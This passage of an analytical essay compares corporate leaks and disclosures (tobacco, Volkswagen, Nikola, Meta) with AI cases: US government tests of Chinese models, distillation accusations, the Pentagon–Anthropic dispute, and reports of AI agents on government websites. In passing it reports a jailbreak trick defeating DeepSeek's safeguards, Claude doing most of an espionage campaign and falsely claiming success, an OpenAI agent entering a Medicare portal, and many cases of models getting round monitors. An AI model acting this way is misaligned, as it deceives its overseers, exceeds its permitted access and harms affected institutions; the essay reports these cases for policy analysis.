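Brown & Williamson could have dismissed the anonymous photocopies as forgeries, but it gave up that defence when it claimed, as PBS reported, that someone had stolen the papers from its files. It sued to remove them from the university's library, and American Libraries' *Tobacco firm sues library to turn over archive, user info* (1995) reported that it also wanted information about the people who had read them. An AI developer that asked a court to make a newspaper return a leaked memo would likewise confirm that the memo was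 real, because it could hardly demand the memo back as its property while calling it fake.

The university argued that the papers were already in the public domain, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, and a San Francisco court ruled in its favour on 25 May 1995. The California Supreme Court then let the university release the papers. A company lawyer complained that the decision invited anyone to steal documents and "launder them through the UCSF library", quoted in The Independent's *US tobacco company loses 'addiction' case*. They went online that summer.

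Whoever filled the box had chosen damaging pages, so readers could fairly wonder what the rest of the files showed. Lawsuits largely resolved that doubt, because plaintiffs can demand documents that a leaker didn't select. By 1998, Minnesota's case against the tobacco industry had forced the companies to produce tens of millions of pages. Smokers had been suing the industry for about forty years with almost no success when, in 1996, a Florida jury that had seen some of the Brown & Williamson papers awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a smoker with lung cancer.

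The main change came in November 1998, four and a half years after the box arrived, when the largest companies agreed with 46 states to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. Publicity alone had not got them to do that. Mississippi had been preparing the first state lawsuit for months when Glantz received the box, and filed it eleven days later. The leak gave the states better evidence for a case they already meant to bring.

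### Volkswagen, 2014 and 2015

The Volkswagen case began with measurements that anyone with the right equipment could repeat. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with instruments attached to their exhausts. The team published its results in May 2014. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted roughly 15 to 35 times that amount and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the official laboratory test.

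The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. This mattered because Volkswagen told regulators for more than a year that technical faults and unexpected driving conditions explained its cars' excess emissions. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update, but California's Air Resources Board (CARB) tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution.

In the summer of 2015, CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* states that every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate. Volkswagen therefore stood to lose a year's diesel sales. On 3 September it admitted that its software recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only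 during the test.

The regulators announced the violation on 18 September and said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, and its chief executive resigned on 23 September. Volkswagen had already confessed before this scandal, so the scandal can't have caused the confession. The company had been able to dispute the discrepancy for sixteen months while it was public but obscure, but the threat to withhold certificates led it to confess within weeks.

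Legal power alone wasn't enough, though. The EPA had certified these cars since the 2009 models because it had no reason to suspect them, and EPA (2015) credited the West Virginia tests with raising the questions that led to the investigation.

Volkswagen also admitted no more than it had to. When the EPA accused it on 2 November of fitting similar software to larger diesel engines, it first denied the charge. On 19 November, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, company officials told the agency that the software had been in all its American 3-litre diesels since 2009. If an AI developer admits to misconduct involving one model, a regulator should probably check its similar models too.

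An evaluator who finds that an AI model behaves worse in ordinary use than in official tests would be in the West Virginia team's position, except that American developers don't need a certificate to release a model. A developer could therefore keep disputing her method for as long as its customers tolerated it.

### Hindenburg Research and Nikola, 2020

The electric-truck company Nikola went public in June 2020 and announced a partnership with General Motors on 8 September. Two days later the short seller Hindenburg Research published *Nikola*, a 67-page report that called the company "an intricate fraud". Hindenburg offered recorded phone calls, text messages, private emails and photographs as evidence that Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, had made dozens of false statements.

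In the best-known allegation, Hindenburg claimed that a truck shown moving along a road in a Nikola promotional video had no working drive system and that Nikola had rolled it down a hill. Before publishing, Hindenburg had a contact try the same slope in a Honda, which rolled 2.1 miles in neutral and reached 56 miles per hour, according to Fortune. Hindenburg stood to profit if investors believed the claim, but they didn't need to trust the firm, because anyone with a car could repeat the test on the same road.

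Nikola's shares fell 8 per cent on the first day, according to Reuters' *Nikola accused of being a fraud in critical report* (2020), and the company accused Hindenburg of manipulating them. On 11 September it called the allegations false without answering any of them specifically. *Nikola shares slump after blanket denial of short-seller report* (Nicola and Welch, 2020) reported a further fall of as much as 18 per cent that day. A fuller reply on 14 September accused Hindenburg of distortions, according to Ludlow's *Nikola releases fuller denial of short seller Hindenburg's allegations* (2020). But about the video of its truck, Nikola said only that it had never claimed the truck was driving under its own power, which most readers took as confirmation of Hindenburg's point.

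Milton resigned as chairman on 20 September, ten days after the report. This was the quickest change in the four cases. Publicity seems to have worked, though he may also have been responding to inquiries by the financial regulator and the Justice Department, which became public within a week of the report. In November, General Motors dropped its plan to take a stake in Nikola.

Federal prosecutors charged Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, in July 2021. That December, Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's civil case, without admitting or denying the findings. In October 2022 a jury convicted Milton on three fraud counts and acquitted him on a fourth. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025 before he had served any of it. Nikola had filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

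The verdict supports Hindenburg's central accusation against Milton. It doesn't follow that exposure made Nikola a more honest company, because the change of leadership and the investigations happened together. Few AI developers are as vulnerable as Nikola, which had almost no sales and whose value depended on investors believing Milton. A large developer that loses some investors' confidence can still point to a product that works.

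### The Facebook Files, 2021

The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on Facebook's internal documents on 13 September 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had given the documents to the newspaper, Congress and the financial regulator. She identified herself as the source on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later. The most damaging material was Facebook's own research on Instagram, including a slide in which researchers told colleagues that the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

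Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, didn't dispute that the documents were genuine, but argued that the newspaper had selected from them and misread them. It pointed out that the figure of one in three referred to girls who already had body-image problems. The research had covered twelve difficulties, such as loneliness and anxiety, and for each of the other eleven, more of the girls who had the difficulty thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. A developer could reply in much the same way to a critic who published one failed test out of twelve. Facebook's reply was partly reasonable, but the twelve questions weren't equally important, and relieving loneliness doesn't make a product safe if it worsens eating disorders. The girls were also reporting what they believed about Instagram, which is weak evidence of its actual effect, whether good or bad.

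On 27 September, two weeks after the first article, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. No regulator had ordered the pause, so it is fairly good evidence that publicity can stop a plan. However, state attorneys general had been urging the company to drop the project since May. The plan was easy to give up because the product didn't exist yet.

But by 2022, executives in another part of the company had decided to open Meta's virtual-reality (VR) headsets to children aged 10 to 12, according to a letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2025). The minimum age had been 13. The effort was called Project Salsa. Meta gave up what had become public but kept its aim of attracting younger users, much as Hizballah had moved its workshops.

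Legal change came more slowly. Haugen testified to British and European legislators, and the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act later imposed duties on large platforms, but governments had drafted both before the leak. The US Senate passed a children's online safety bill in 2024, but the House never voted on it. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram two months after the leak, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* reported that by July 2026 four of them were seeking up to $1.4 trillion in penalties, close to Meta's market value. In September 2024, three years after the leak and with the lawsuits under way, Meta moved teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings. The timing of this change to the core product suggests that fear of the courts and of new laws mattered more than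 the original embarrassment.

### Meta's internal research after the leak

Haugen's most damaging documents came from Facebook's research on its own users. After such a leak, a company can make its product safer, or it can stop recording the product's problems. In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents, alleging that Meta had stopped recording problems.

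*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes the change in most detail. Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, so he saw its research before and after Haugen's leak. He testified that after the leak, researchers on sensitive subjects had to show their plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer at every stage. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he added that lawyers had edited the results in nearly every report he published after the leak.

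One of Sattizahn's surveys found that harm in virtual reality had caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. He testified that a Meta lawyer then told him to remove all questions about emotional harm from future surveys. If Meta removed them, later surveys could not show whether the problem had got better or worse.

Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's use of the headsets, gave similar evidence. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) lists proposed topics that lawyers rejected as too "sensitive" or "risky", including the kinds of harm children were suffering. The senators' letter describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and eating disorders. Researchers also could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, the subject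 of the most embarrassing leaked slide.

Meta rejects this account. Its spokesperson told Fox News that the claims rested on "selectively leaked internal documents" and that, since the start of 2022, Meta had approved nearly 180 studies at Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets, on topics including youth safety and well-being. Meta also says that lawyers only advise, that research leaders choose the studies, and that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

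The figure of 180 doesn't show whether research increased or fell after the leak, because nobody has given a matching figure for the years before it. Savage also notes that Meta sometimes approved a study and then never ran it. Sattizahn says the whistleblowers did many of the studies themselves, and that their complaint was about what lawyers removed from the studies. The privacy argument is harder for an outsider to judge. In the disputed German interview, the researchers spoke to a mother and her older son about a younger boy. They say the law did not apply because they didn't question the younger boy or record who he was.

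In this case, documents from a lawsuit are better evidence than either side's account. On 23 October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand over four sets of messages between its researchers, dated from November 2022 to July 2023. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work on teenagers. Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the messages. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, a much weaker conclusion than finding that it had.

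Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce defended the lawyers' conduct, arguing in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that the ruling threatened routine advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits. In July 2026 the appeals court declined to intervene only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026).

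### Whether the leak caused the screening

It is well established that lawyers screened safety research at Meta after 2021, but less clear that they did so because of Haugen. The judge connected their advice to the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, which federal courts had combined by October 2022, a month before the first of the messages. Tobacco lawyers did much the same without being prompted by a leak. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) used the Brown & Williamson papers to show how the company's lawyers had managed its science with future lawsuits in mind.

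Meta may also have been suppressing unfavourable research already. In a study called Project Mercury, which began in 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta shut the project down, as Jacobs describes from court filings in *Meta shut down an internal study*. Meta says the method was flawed because people who expected to feel better without Facebook did feel better. This is a serious objection, since participants knew whether they had quit, but a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study.

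The whistleblowers Sattizahn and Savage both moved to the virtual-reality division in early 2022, a few months after the leak, so some of what they noticed may have been the difference between two departments. However, Savage heard the same complaints from researchers working on Instagram.

Other evidence ties the changes directly to the leak. Meta told The Washington Post that it had introduced changes after Haugen's disclosures, and disputes only their purpose, which it says was to make research accurate and useful. In an internal FAQ on the changes, it told researchers that its "culture of openness" had to be balanced against the risks of sharing sensitive research. Savage testified that research leaders and her assigned lawyer told her the new rules would "protect" researchers if their work leaked. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in 2026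 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because a famous leak had shown him how people would misinterpret it. His testimony was about keeping research inside the company rather than screening it there, but as a Meta employee he had no reason to help the whistleblowers.

The leak therefore probably led Meta to tighten control over its research, and the lawsuits then gave its lawyers another reason to do so. The two causes are hard to separate because the leak also helped bring about the lawsuits. Nobody outside Meta can say how many useful studies were not done because of the tighter control.

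The screening seems to have kept information from Meta's own managers as well as from outsiders. At trial in August 2026, the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before its chief executive saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". He answered that "this is all news to me" (Atkins 2026, *'News To Me'*). Withholding information in this way lets an executive deny knowing about a problem, but it also prevents him from fixing it.

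If lawyers at an AI developer responded to a leak in the same way, the managers deciding on a release might never learn of a failed test. Leaks are probably more likely to have this effect when the tests are voluntary. A law requiring developers to run particular tests and keep the original results would make it harder for them to respond to a leak by testing less. Sattizahn reached a similar conclusion about Meta and asked Congress to mandate research that the company could not control.

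## AI cases: governments as disclosers, targets and audiences

A company's lawyers can keep research on its products out of reports and presentations, but they can't stop a government from running its own tests. Since 2025 the US government has published several tests of Chinese AI models. It has also accused Chinese companies of copying American models and has publicly disagreed with an American developer over military use.

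### American tests of Chinese models

The published tests mostly concern DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that release open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter these models.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from CAISI's parent institute, reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the comparison an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

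In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". His best point is that DeepSeek's own app sends users' words to servers in China, whereas a downloaded copy of the model sends nothing, so a national security warning should distinguish between them. He also complained that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody could reproduce, and that it compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The last complaint is partly wrong, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight. Still, one such model is a poor basis for judging whether weak safeguards are specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. Hartford has a stake in the argument because he makes "uncensored" models himself, but readers can check most of his points independently.

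CAISI's next report, in December 2025, was drier. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones, and that it was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but also published the scores, so readers can check that description. The scores are more mixed than it suggests. On one of two hacking benchmarks, Kimi K2 Thinking got 50.5 per cent against 36.7 for DeepSeek's model, and on the other both got 40.

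### How CAISI arrived at "about 8 months"

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026. A week later CAISI (2026) put its capabilities about 8 months behind the American frontier. To get that figure, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability

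p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures across 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The method can compare models given different tests, provided the tests overlap enough.

On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves 50 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

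CAISI converted the gap from points into months by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. The figure therefore also depends on how fast American models improved, and the same gap in points would have equalled more months if they had improved more slowly.

It also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight and divided each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. The last column below applies this rule to the nine benchmarks used to test V4 Pro.

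| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 20% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 10% |
| Three contests (average) | Mathematics | 98% | 96% | 20% |

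V4 Pro trailed by 33 to 39 points on the first three benchmarks, which carry half the weight, and by 7 or fewer on all the others. The small gaps on the others somewhat understate the difference, since models close to 100 per cent have little room to pull ahead.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the large gap to the same three benchmarks and criticised each one. CAISI had run only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. PortBench is CAISI's own private benchmark. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are also not public, using a different method from the public leaderboard.

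CAISI's report answers some of this. It states that CAISI chose its benchmarks beforehand and didn't pick them for their results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to advertise. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it set the model up properly. Readers have to take the claim about the benchmarks on trust, unless CAISI published the list before it began testing.

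One good reason to keep tests private is that a high score on a public benchmark may partly mean that the model has seen the questions before. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, which builds benchmarks with CAISI, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. V4 Pro did well on public tests and badly on private ones. Overfitting would produce that gap, but so would private tests that demanded skills V4 Pro lacks, and outsiders who can't see the questions can't tell the two explanations apart.

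Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple software to work with. They would rather test each model in the software it was trained to use, though that might raise American scores as much as Chinese ones. They disagree about the gap between open and closed models, which Brand thinks is small and Lambert thinks is larger.

### Three to six months, or eight

DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). That is a larger gap than in CAISI's summary of DeepSeek's data, which put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so three months is a believable minimum. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap felt larger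 than DeepSeek admitted.

Other estimates fall in between. Using an index from the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Lambert estimate that the gap has been 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. UK AISI estimated 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones.

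CAISI's estimate of 8 months is at the high end but not unreasonable. The trend is more doubtful. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a growing gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* gave the same reading, but noted that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. UK AISI's figures suggest the gap is shrinking. One chart that relied heavily on three benchmarks was not enough to support a headline that China is falling behind.

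An American developer might be more cautious if the published gap were 8 months rather than 3. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a decisive race, a leader that knows it's far ahead can take more safety precautions than one with a rival close behind. It is unknown whether any developer used the figure that way.

### What the test of Kimi K3 added

Outsiders with enough computing power could have run the public benchmarks on all these models, so CAISI's earlier reports mainly added scores on tests that nobody else could run. UK AISI and CAISI went further in their July 2026 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They measured the model's hacking ability before Moonshot had released the weights, and compared it with that of American models whose safeguards were switched off. Ordinary customers never see those models without safeguards.

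Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of breaking into browser software, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

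The same assessment supports two different accounts of Kimi K3. The model was far behind the best American models, but it could sometimes attack a small, badly defended network without human help, and its safeguards did nothing to prevent this in the tests. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out. The timing gave network defenders a little notice and left Moonshot almost no time to change anything, even if it wanted to.

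Someone worried about American developers might find the comparison figures more alarming than Kimi K3's results. Four closed models already on sale had completed the simulated attack in earlier tests, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI used these results as a comparison for a Chinese model, so most readers would think about how far China lagged.

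### CAISI stops publishing

The Kimi K3 assessment appeared the month after the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The order evidently still allowed a report that a Chinese model lagged. If results on Chinese models are published but results on American ones are not, the public gets a biased sample even when every published score is accurate.

By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

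Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring more money to the office, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI, whose models the office tests, had also asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. A developer with good results benefits when people trust the examiner. Lasting suspicion of political control would make the office's next report on a Chinese model easier to dismiss, even if it was correct.

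### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Developers can also disclose what foreign governments do with their products. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its model Claude to spy on about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

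The report described the campaign stage by stage but didn't name the victims. It also left out the technical traces that other security teams could have searched for on their own networks, and several independent researchers complained that this made its claims impossible to check. Anthropic may have been protecting the victims or its own methods of detection, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of who the attackers were and how much Claude had done unaided.

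Anthropic's motives don't settle whether its report was accurate. Anthropic admitted that its product, Claude, had carried out attacks and had sometimes falsely reported success, which a company wouldn't normally invent. But the report also advertised Claude as capable of most of a spy agency's legwork. The House Homeland Security Committee took the report seriously enough to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, and a few months later the committee began investigating Chinese models.

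### The copying accusations

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission (Los Angeles Times, *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley*, 2026). OpenAI had made similar allegations since early 2025, when it said it was banning accounts it suspected of distilling its models. Beijing called the claims "groundless".

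Anthropic's main evidence was a count of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. It gave these as totals for the three companies and attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' article attributed both totals to DeepSeek, overstating the number of exchanges Anthropic had alleged against it roughly a hundredfold.

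The White House repeated the accusation in April, the day before V4 came out. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) through millions of requests. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

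The agencies named the companies and the American models involved, giving more detail than Ned Price did about the Russian film in 2022. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports the claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. But the records that would prove this belong to the American companies, which would like customers to think less of their Chinese competitors. A government endorsement adds credibility only to the extent that people trust the agencies to have checked the records independently.

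Some copying probably took place, since many companies reported it. But the volume the agencies reported isn't enough to establish their claim that distillation forms the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.04 per cent of the 28 trillion used to train a very small model that Brand and Lambert mention. Copied answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, however, because developers use them late in training to teach reasoning or coding, so their contribution could still be large. To measure it, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data.

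The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies said this figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If they're right, DeepSeek was less efficient than investors believed in early 2025.

American companies' own conduct weakens the complaint's moral case, but not its factual claims. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, and the American company Anysphere built its coding model on a version of Kimi.

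Publication had a drawback and a possible benefit unrelated to persuasion. The agencies listed patterns of use that can reveal copiers. The list helps American companies catch them, but copiers can also use it to learn what to change, an example of what Carnegie and Carson call adaptation costs. The agencies also advised companies to secretly alter their answers to confirmed copiers. Any copying firm that reads this has reason to doubt the data it has already collected, even if no American company follows the advice.

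### What followed the tests and accusations

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of theft through distillation. By the autumn, officials had still not restricted or punished any of them, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The State Department had told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

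The accusations don't seem to have put off American customers. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes usage figures, were Chinese. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. Sales might have grown even faster without the accusations, but whoever chose that model for the website could be expected to know about them.

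Price explains much of this. In September 2025, CAISI's tests suggested that a comparable American model cost 35 per cent less to use than DeepSeek's best. By May 2026, they showed that V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI deserves some credit for publishing the later result, which weakened its own government's argument, and doing so makes its other findings easier to believe.

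Congress reacted more strongly than the market. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation that drew on company records, classified briefings and the September advisory. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they mainly recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. DeepSeek was already barred from federal civilian systems. The chairmen had been hostile to Chinese technology before they saw the evidence.

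The case against Chinese models had also changed. In 2025 Lutnick argued that they were dangerous to rely on because they were weak. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that they were dangerous because they had become strong, and that nobody could still assume they were six months behind in cybersecurity. Both arguments can be true, since a model may be easy to hijack and good at hacking. The committee pointed out that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. But a sceptical buyer will notice that officials drew the same conclusion from opposite findings. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender who wants to cause alarm regardless of the truth conveys no information. American officials have come close enough to that position to lose some of their audience.

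The administration has since considered a different kind of disclosure, requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, which called it a "name and shame" campaign. It would put pressure on companies that use the models, such as Airbnb, rather than on Chinese developers such as Alibaba. This makes sense because Airbnb has American customers to lose, but it would work only if those customers care who made the models. If most large companies disclosed that they use Chinese models, the 

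practice could come to look normal, which is the pessimism that Carnegie and Carson describe.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government itself became the subject of disclosures in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

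Both sides made the dispute public. In mid-February, unnamed officials told reporters that the Pentagon might drop Anthropic. On 26 February, the day before a deadline set by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Amodei published a statement refusing his terms. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract over the company's concerns about the two uses.

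Hegseth and Amodei disagreed before Amodei made his public statement. Hegseth had already set his deadline, and Amodei said that Anthropic's contracts had never included either use. Publicity may have hardened both positions, since Amodei couldn't have accepted Hegseth's terms after his statement without looking weak to his own staff, and the Pentagon couldn't easily have settled the week after the president's order. But neither side has produced evidence of this, such as a private offer that was withdrawn after the first newspaper stories.

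Anthropic and the US government were soon working together despite their public positions. DIGITIMES reported in April that American security agencies were adopting Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's risk label on the company, and Mother Jones reported that the company's relations with the White House were much better by September. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and a government can quickly set aside a dispute with a company whose product it needs. This gave Anthropic leverage that few targets or disclosers have.

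OpenAI's agreement drew attention later, in September, when The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked the company for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request. This may be less alarming than it sounds. A model built for the public might refuse to discuss weapons that a military planner discusses every day, and removing those refusals would not mean removing every limit. The request also shows only what the Pentagon wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to build. A leaked list of what the tool must still refuse would be more useful.

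Even so, the phrase suggests that the Pentagon wanted fewer limits from AI developers generally, not just in its earlier dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI has a military contract worth up to $200 million, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others have their own agreements. A developer that objects in public therefore has to expect that a competitor will take the work, as OpenAI did in February. Exposing the terms would put more pressure on the Pentagon if several suppliers had refused them together.

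### AI agents on government websites

Governments have also learned that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had been active on their systems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It said it didn't consider any of these interactions a breach. The Australian government itself disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

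A developer that is first to report on itself chooses which incidents to disclose and how to describe them, and "interacted" sounds milder than "entered". A government has its own access records and can decide for itself what to call an intrusion. But only the developer has the agent's instructions and the record of what the agent did beforehand, so the government may know that something got in without knowing why. People also need to know whether the agent only entered a portal or also read patients' records before they can judge how serious the incident was.

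OpenAI has described only a small selection of incidents. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had got round monitors or safeguards, while OpenAI had recently published six examples of worrying behaviour. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because companies deliberately provoke many such cases in internal tests and most did no known harm. But a government can't learn from six examples whether any of the other cases involved its systems. It can search its own records if the developer tells it what to look for, but at present the developer decides whether to tell it.

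## AI cases: staff, press, victims and rival laboratories

Developers can choose what to tell a government only while nobody else has the information. Since 2024, former employees, newspapers, a hacked company and more than two dozen anonymous insiders have made public things that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept private. Both companies have also deliberately published some of their own secrets. The useful facts in each case are what the company had kept private, who revealed it, who confirmed or disputed it, what changed afterwards, and whether the company had already decided on that change. The last matters because several changes that seem to follow a revelation began before it.

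### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

In the earliest case, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company, or they could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that staff had been rewriting the exit papers for about a month. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it released them from the promise.

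If Altman was right about the rewriting, people leaving later would have got better terms even without the leak. But he didn't mention any earlier plan to release those who had already signed, so the leak probably caused their release. OpenAI could also give way easily, because it didn't have to postpone a model or give up any revenue. And it needed the goodwill of the engineers who were reading the story.

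### The Claude Mythos drafts

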